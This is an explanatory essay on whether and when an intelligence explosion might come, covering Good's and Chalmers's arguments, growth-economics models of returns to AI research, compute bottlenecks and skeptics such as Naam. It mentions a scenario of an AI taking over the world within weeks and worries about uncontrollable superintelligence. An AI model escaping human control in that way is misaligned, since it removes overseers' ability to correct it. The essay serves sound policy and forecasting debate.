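# When an intelligence explosion might come, and whether policy should wait for clearer evidence

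## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is in dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems that do AI research produce better AI researchers, which produce still better ones, so that years of AI progress happen within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing AI very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models. Some people who had worried about the coming decade now worry about the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly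 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), though critics still contest many of their premises.

People disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is near, and about whether work on its risks has to begin before anyone can tell. People often confuse the two questions, partly because the terms are used loosely.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The argument from this definition has four steps.

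1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any human can.
3. If humans managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, a better designer could design something better still.
4. The new machine can do the same for its own successor, and so on.

Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations sometimes drop that condition. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

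The argument depends on step 1, because a machine that can design machines could design one that also designs machines. A machine that beat every human at chess would not change how fast machines are built.

Step 1 does not settle how much better each successor will be. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument with numbered premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny. He wrote "AI" for a system at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or active prevention.

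The move from AI+ to AI++ needs an assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Then a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which may not be long if the generations are quick. Now suppose that a 10 per cent gain makes possible only a 5 per cent gain at the next step, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The whole series adds up to about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. AI improves AI at every step in both cases, and only one of them is an explosion. (Economists have turned this into a formal condition on how fast research gets harder as it goes on.)

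Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he found the proportionality thesis plausible on the whole. He pointed out that Turing seems to have been only modestly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it covers a single step, and the thesis has to hold for many successive steps.

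The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence, which many psychologists doubt exists. Chalmers showed that it works for any self-amplifying ability, such as programming, where a system with more of the ability can create successors with proportionately more of it. Other abilities, such as doing science or making weapons, then explode only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one. Today's version of the argument treats AI research as the self-amplifying ability, so AI research ability could explode while other skills lag behind.

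A related idea, the speed explosion, concerns faster thinking rather than better thinking. If AIs that design hardware take two years to double the speed of the hardware they run on, the next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and the total time for all the doublings converges on four years. Physical limits would stop the speedup well short of infinity. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

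### Vinge, and the 2008 debate

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public under the name "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extrapolated from decades of steady progress in computer hardware, and Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a ban merely hands the lead to someone else.

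In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts ("foom" means a very fast intelligence explosion). In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarised it, an AI that surpasses humans at building AI could improve itself enough to take over the world within perhaps weeks or even hours. Hanson expected any superintelligence to arrive gradually and from many places at once, with no single project leaping ahead.

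### What the words mean

"Recursive self-improvement" means AI systems building better AI systems, but writers disagree about how much automation the term requires. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report, applies it whenever existing models contribute to more powerful successors. By that definition, it began as soon as engineers at AI companies used AI to write code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says it begins in earnest when humans are increasingly out of the loop, progress leads to faster progress, and there is reason to expect this to continue through what would once have been many years' worth of advances. He grants that no single moment marks the start. A company can therefore truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement is under way without indicating whether an explosion will follow.

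A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. Takeoff is the growth in capabilities once AI does most AI research, and it can be fast or slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction early on, writing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence might take quite a while to arrive, but that the last stretch, from roughly human-level AI onwards, might take days rather than years. In some of the simulations behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by contrast, AI takes over AI research entirely, but the explosion then stalls until developers get more compute (computing power for training models and running experiments).

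The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and other commentators now borrow its milestones.

| Milestone | The test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
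| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance that separates those humans from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The exact wording of a milestone affects when it is reached. In December 2025 the group described an Automated Coder as a system that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, instead asked whether a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI coders. A company might prefer to lose its engineers even while they are still useful, so this milestone can be reached before AI can literally replace them. Wording matters for the Superhuman AI Researcher for the same reason, because automated researchers might outperform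 an all-human team while a mixed team outperforms both.

An Automated Coder may lack research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but someone still has to decide which ones to run with limited compute. The AI Futures Project treats the intelligence explosion proper as the stage after a Superhuman AI Researcher exists.

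People can give different dates without disagreeing, because they may be dating different events. One person might mean automated research when they say 2027, while another means robots that can build factories when they say 2040. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Dates can also differ within a single forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, but put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Mowshowitz lists other events that people date under the same heading, including the first large effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions stop mattering, and human extinction.

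Forecasters who agree on which event they are predicting may still disagree about when it will happen. They often extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Two people can therefore accept the same time-horizon data and predict different years.

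### Is it near, and must the work start first?

Whether an explosion is near is a forecasting question, and most careful people answer it with a probability. Mowshowitz, for instance, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Whether to begin work beforehand also depends on how long the work takes, what would be lost if it turned out to be premature, and whether it can succeed. If preparation takes fifteen years, it would not be finished in time for an explosion twelve years away, even if it began today.

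All four combinations of answers are possible. Lifland and colleagues expect an explosion soon and want immediate action. They think companies are not on course to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers intend, so they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, thinks superintelligence is probably not coming this decade. But in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he says it could be out of human control when it does come unless people radically improve their work on AI safety. Chalmers took a similar position in 2010. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he held that even a small chance of an explosion made it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. Yudkowsky,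 Shulman and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that their institute didn't know exactly when an explosion would occur but wanted to make its consequences good regardless.

A post on the economics site Econlib is representative of the view that an intelligence explosion is not near and that work on it can wait. Its author finds superintelligence implausible and is unconcerned about it, because observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. Applied to policy, that reasoning favors waiting until there is something to observe. Hanson has made the more developed case for waiting.

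The remaining combination is that an explosion is near and preparation is pointless. The economist Noah Smith comes closest to this view in his newsletter Noahpinion, although he takes no side on the date. He argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and he doesn't believe anyone could stop progress completely. He also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up, because in a real explosion the AI would be doing that research itself. A convincing account of what people could achieve with two to five extra years might answer his argument, but better evidence about dates would not. Smith considers that much extra time insignificant, while Mowshowitz considers it what is most needed.

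### What exactly could wait

"Work on the risks" covers activities with very different costs, and it is quite reasonable to postpone some of them and not others.

Conceptual research takes the fewest resources, mostly researchers' time. It involves working out what could go wrong, what it would take to control a system more capable than its makers, and which observations would count as warning signs. The case for waiting rests on the real risk of spending that time on the wrong sort of machine. Chalmers believed in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and anyone who agreed had grounds to doubt that detailed technical work would fit the eventual systems. His own analysis of the premises has held up better because it did not depend on how the systems would work.

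Binding limits on development are at the other extreme. A pause, or a legal cap on the pace of progress, would delay any benefits of the technology, among which Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty. Limits may also give the lead to rivals who ignore them, as Vinge warned. The demand for strong evidence first has the most force here, because this is where acting on a false alarm would do the most harm. Besides the call for a pause, existing proposals include a five-part vision of AI legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Zvi reports in *AI #197*.

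Institutions and measurements fall in between. They include outside evaluators with access to AI companies, rules for audits, and agreed ways of tracking progress. OpenAI, for example, has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The case for waiting is that people may choose the wrong measure, and that openness can hurt the companies. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying that it was proprietary and could help competitors. But if nobody records the speed of progress now, nobody will be able to estimate later whether it has doubled. Waiting for clearer evidence also requires somebody to gather it, and METR's access currently depends on company policy.

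This may be why people who disagree about nearly everything else all ask for better evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent and complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, told readers that the debate most urgently needs far more and far better concrete evidence.

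## When would AI research that speeds itself up run away?

Economists who study AI research describe Chalmers's problem of diminishing returns with three measurable quantities: how much effort goes into research, how fast the software improves, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Their equation comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones used a version of it in 1995 to model how research drives growth.

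### The growth model

Let S stand for software efficiency, meaning how much work AI does on a fixed stock of chips. If engineers find a way to get the same work out of half the chips, S doubles. Let R be research effort and g the growth rate of S. Then

g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means they duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as S rises. S^(−β) shrinks, so a team of constant size makes proportional progress more and more slowly.

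The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, we can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

While humans do the research, R depends on hiring. Now suppose AI does all of it. Doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply, so R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

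g = k · S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. This is because doubling the software doubles the effort, and doubling the effort produces r further doublings of the software.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table's figures are for λ = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of six months.

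| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.3 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 4.8 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 6 months | 14.6 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 38 months | 5 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 55 months. In theory, efficiency would become infinite that long after AI takes over the research.

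The columns start out much alike. The second doubling takes 5.3 months in the explosive case and 6 months in the steady one. Published estimates of how fast AI software is improving range from about threefold to tenfold a year, which is too rough to tell the two cases apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model to make the general point that research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. In the equation above, anything that simply makes researchers more productive raises k, which speeds up every doubling but leaves r unchanged. METR's estimate that Anthropic now develops AI about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1.

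The same paper extends the model to several organisations that share improvements. The field can then be self-amplifying even when no single company is, so an estimate for one company may understate the total effect.

### What the model leaves out

No real process would complete the infinite series. By the 47th doubling at r = 1.2, software would be about 70 trillion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would have to arrive in less than a day, but developers need time to train and test a new model. Software also has limits, since no program will ever make a pocket calculator do the work of a top human expert.

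In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate where the limits are. They start from the human brain, which they assume performs about 10^24 calculations in thirty years of learning. They guess that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28, so it could become ten thousand times more efficient before it matched a human learner. AI could also surpass human efficiency, because a brain gets very little data for its size, people spend only part of the day on relevant material, and evolution had to build brains out of cells. Combining such factors, and allowing for uncertainty in the starting point, they put the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of that first system. For comparison, the largest past gain they found was about a hundredfold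 over three years. They acknowledge that this part of their model involves a lot of guesswork. They let r fall with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, so an explosion in their model speeds up for a while and then slows down.

They also tested whether training time would slow progress. In one version, training runs must halve in length each time the pace of progress doubles, and developers use some of their software gains to shorten them. This barely changed the results.

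The model also assumes that AI improves all software evenly, which is a more troublesome simplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that relies on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half the computing. If AI makes its algorithm ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises to 1.8 times its original level. Even if AI makes it infinitely efficient, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress can therefore accelerate and then stall until AI learns to improve the other algorithm, a pattern the economists call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers want an existing model to run faster, and least with new model designs.

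*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Cunningham, Shetty and other METR researchers then measured agents' progress per dollar on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, so they are weak evidence about later models. But if the pattern holds generally, more AI labour is a poor substitute for more human labour, and R stops rising in proportion to S.

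A real acceleration could also be narrow. In Cunningham and colleagues' setup, whether progress runs away depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms, not on what they call "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. Progress in software and mathematics could therefore take off while progress on messier tasks continues at roughly its old pace.

### Experiments need computers

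The worked example treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training runs of released models. AI can multiply research labour much faster than anyone can build the data centres that experiments need.

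If research effort depends equally on labour and compute (R = L^½ · C^½) and compute stays fixed, doubling software efficiency still doubles labour but raises research effort by only 41 per cent. The growth rate becomes k · S^(λ/2−β), and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. With r at 1.2, the first three doublings take 6, 7.6 and 9.5 months. A thousandfold improvement takes more than seventeen years, up from 38 months.

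Even that formula may overstate what extra labour can do. It assumes that 1 per cent more labour adds half a per cent to research effort, however much labour there already is and however little compute. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The half-and-half formula has an elasticity of 1. Above 1, good researchers can stand in for compute, for instance by designing small experiments that reveal as much as large ones. Below 1, a shortage of compute leaves their ideas waiting to be tested.

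The next table gives the increase in research effort when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| AI labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers alone can at most double research effort. The formula is then R = 2/(1/L + 1/C). As L grows, 1/L vanishes and R approaches 2C, which depends only on compute. Every elasticity below 1 implies a cap, but the cap may be very high. At 0.9, it is about 500 times the starting effort. The first row also shows why experience is a poor guide here, because a company that had only doubled its researchers could hardly tell the three cases apart.

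Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for an explosion with fixed compute. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- Above 1, the original threshold applies, and r has to exceed 1. Compute matters less and less as labour piles up. This can take a while: with an elasticity of 2 and an r of 1.2, the doublings get longer until AI labour has grown 25-fold, and only then start getting shorter.
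- At exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1, as in the half-and-half example.
- Below 1, β has to be negative, which means that research gets easier as it goes on. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant team of humans could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

They then tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. Chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should have shifted heavily towards chips. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database and wages from financial statements and job postings, and they used the rental prices of the chips each company probably used.

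The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. A second specification counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. The cost of these experiments has risen faster than wages because the models keep growing. This specification gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

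So the two specifications give opposite answers, and the data don't show which is right. The baseline estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It stays between 1.5 and 2.6 in most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, but a different calculation of that price lowers it to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout.

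A bigger problem for the second specification is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the result as long as it is constant. But if it has changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption forces the number of large experiments to stay constant. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, which suggests that outsiders know little about this ratio. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials instead. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with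 both.

Training runs may create a separate bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on companies building ever bigger models, and it could end if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a serious objection but reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they planned to build large models. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers or AIs would look for different algorithms.

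### What are the returns to research?

Most estimates of r are based on one body of work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, compares how fast research inputs and efficiency grew in several areas of software. It estimates an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. Whitfill and Wu consider the paper's evidence imperfect and mixed across areas, but think it leaves an explosion possible if compute is not a bottleneck.

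Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on these figures at Forethought in 2025, arguing that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had fully automated the research. A few months later, Davidson and Houlden adjusted the figure for computer vision in a series of explicit steps.

| Consideration | Estimate of r after adjusting |
|---|---|
| Historical figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
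| Efficient training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger hardware offers a fresh supply of easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think it about 60 per cent likely that progress would at first accelerate. Their r already accounts for the share of research that depends on compute, which they put at one half. On the labour-only definition used in the worked example, their central estimate would be 2.4, against a threshold of 2. On either definition, the central estimate is 20 per cent above the threshold.

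That is a small margin for an estimate that depends on five successive judgements. For the first adjustment, for example, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, but if they had used 1.7, r would have been about 1.

Their forecast depends less on r than one might expect. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and ask how much faster software would improve on the day this happened. Estimates from surveys of researchers and a simple economic model were mostly between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. Software would then double about every 11 days, compared with every three months recently, in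 their units. With their median values, their formula implies that the feedback loop speeds up progress by only about another sixth over the first eight doublings, which take less than three months. Then r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow.

Davidson and Houlden put the probability that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years into one at about 20 per cent. They don't put much faith in the specific numbers, but the calculation shows that r > 1 is a poor test of whether AI progress would speed up dramatically. A large enough initial jump could deliver several years of progress in one year even if r were slightly below 1, and without a jump, an r slightly above 1 would take years to have a noticeable effect.

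Cunningham and colleagues study the present, when AI assists researchers but has not replaced them. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch calculates for each AI model from many benchmarks. In their mathematical model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

1. The return to research, which is r. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips devoted to research, so they set it to 1.
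2. The proportional increase in research effort from one additional ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
3. The number of ECI points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e). The historical relationship between compute and ECI suggests 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

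Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period to see whether anything like this is happening. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated AI had sped them up about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although they appear to be getting stronger.

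That conclusion depends on two uncertain numbers. Nine per cent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the second half of those 16 points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, which is over the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list Ho's estimate of tenfold across all stages of training. With Ho's figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 per cent, so even the 9 per cent average would exceed it.

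Other corrections point the opposite way. Researchers who work four times as fast do not produce four times as much research if they have to wait for experiments. Research effort may also have grown much faster recently than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If software didn't improve correspondingly faster, r is lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't include this properly because no company publishes how much it spends on running AI for research.

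All of these calculations hold compute fixed or leave out where it comes from. In practice, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to improve AI further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled such loops in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the loops reinforce one another, so together they can pass the threshold even when the software loop alone would not. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly, and shortages of power or capital could interrupt them. Still, a company with growing income may be able to buy enough compute to avoid a bottleneck that appears in a model with fixed compute.

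The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence because some of the same people worked on them. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the Cunningham paper, Halperin worked on both that paper and the working paper with Davidson and Houlden, and nearly everyone relies on Epoch's data. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their own calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

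## Why do some analysts think no explosion is near?

Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration, though by their estimate it falls short by less than a factor of two. Other analysts think the shortfall is much larger, and some doubt that AI research could ever sustain its own acceleration. Few call an explosion impossible, and most are making a claim about the next several years that they could revise if better measurements became available.

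### Naam's case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that even fully automating the process would lead to runaway improvement. He sorts self-improvement into five types. Type 1 covers productivity gains for human researchers. In Types 2 to 4, AI works with more and more autonomy but still runs into diminishing returns. Type 5 is a runaway loop to superintelligence.

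Naam sees real progress on Types 1 and 2 (strong models can already train smaller ones), no clear evidence of Type 3, and even less evidence of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts it will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough. He therefore thinks no explosion is close, but leaves open whether one will ever come.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

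1. AI is already superhuman in narrow areas where a machine can check its own answers, such as chess and formal mathematics. That doesn't automatically give it superhuman judgement elsewhere.
2. Real research is harder than benchmarks. OpenAI's models reach 80 per cent success without human help only on research tasks of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth of the length he extrapolates from benchmark scores.
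3. More AI activity buys far less extra research. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.
4. Overall progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration.
5. Developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and may need better AI as well.
6. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and today's feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

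If tokens were the only input to experiments, the token figures would mean that doubling the number of experiments takes about a thousand times as many tokens. But experiments also need chips, which a coding model can't supply by writing more text. The figures would look the same if the models were excellent and OpenAI was short of compute. They also don't show whether researchers ran larger or better-chosen experiments than before.

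Later evidence has most weakened Naam's claim about acceleration. Naam published in September, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports two objections to METR's finding: the redactions leave it short of empirical rigour, and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, but compute for experiments may have contributed.

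Even if METR is right, a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still give research a one-time speedup. Naam's conclusion therefore depends mostly on how weak the loop is.

### How much stronger would the loop have to be?

Naam's chart of the feedback loop cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues. Multiplying their return to research (1) by the gain in research effort per ECI point (nearly 9 per cent) and the ECI points gained from better software (6.5) gives about 0.56. The loop sustains itself only if this product is above 1, so it would have to be about 1.8 times as strong.

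If Naam's range is right and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, its product is between 0.1 and 0.2. If the other two inputs stay the same, each ECI point would have added only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, AI would have multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6, whereas Cunningham and colleagues allowed for a factor of 4.

The upper figure happens to match the rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI. If that rise measures what AI has added, spreading it over the 16 points implies that the loop is about five times too weak to cause an explosion.

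The next table gives the factor by which the loop would have to strengthen under other assumptions.

| AI's effect on research effort over 16 ECI points | Return to research 0.5 | Return to research 1 | Return to research 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.6 | 1.8 | Already strong enough |
| 2 times | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.6 times | 10.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 times | 18.8 | 9.4 | 4.5 |

In the middle column, software efficiency and research effort are both assumed to triple every year. In the right-hand column, efficiency grows tenfold, in line with Ho's estimate of software progress, while effort triples. In the left-hand column, efficiency triples while effort grows ninefold, as might happen at a company that has recently devoted much more compute to running its own models.

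Two more assumptions matter.

- **Points gained from better software.** If a given software improvement brings half as many ECI points, every figure in the table doubles. Cunningham and colleagues inferred the 6.5 from the effect of extra compute, on the assumption that better algorithms work the same way.
- **Timing.** If AI's whole contribution came in the second half of those 16 points, every current figure halves. A loop that looked 5.2 times too weak would be only 2.6 times too weak.

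Naam's range is defensible. The factor of 4 comes from Anthropic staff estimating how much faster they work, and if labour accounts for half of research effort, making labour four times as productive only doubles the effort. On the same split, Naam's range implies that labour becomes 1.7 to 2.6 times as productive. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the range is a pessimistic estimate of an input that nobody has measured well, and Naam later called it a tentative calibration. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wide disagreement among experts to this lack of strong evidence.

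The factor also doesn't translate into a date, because the date depends on how fast the loop is strengthening. If the loop doubled in strength every year, it would close a fivefold gap in a little over two years and a tenfold gap in a little over three. If it has stopped strengthening, it would never close either gap.

### What a million agents would add

A company might try to make up for a weak feedback loop by running millions of copies of its models. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents get through many problems faster but help much less with a single hard problem.

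Naam describes several ways output can grow with the number of agents. If output is proportional to the number of agents, twice as many agents do twice as much. If it grows as the number of agents raised to a power below 1, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2, and 1,024 times as many at 0.1. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic growth or worse.

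The loop would stop if research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 would then raise output by 10 per cent, and going from a million to two million would raise it by 5 per cent. In the growth model with λ at 1 and r at 1.2, software needs 78 per cent more research effort after each doubling to keep improving at the same pace, which is far more than the extra agents would supply.

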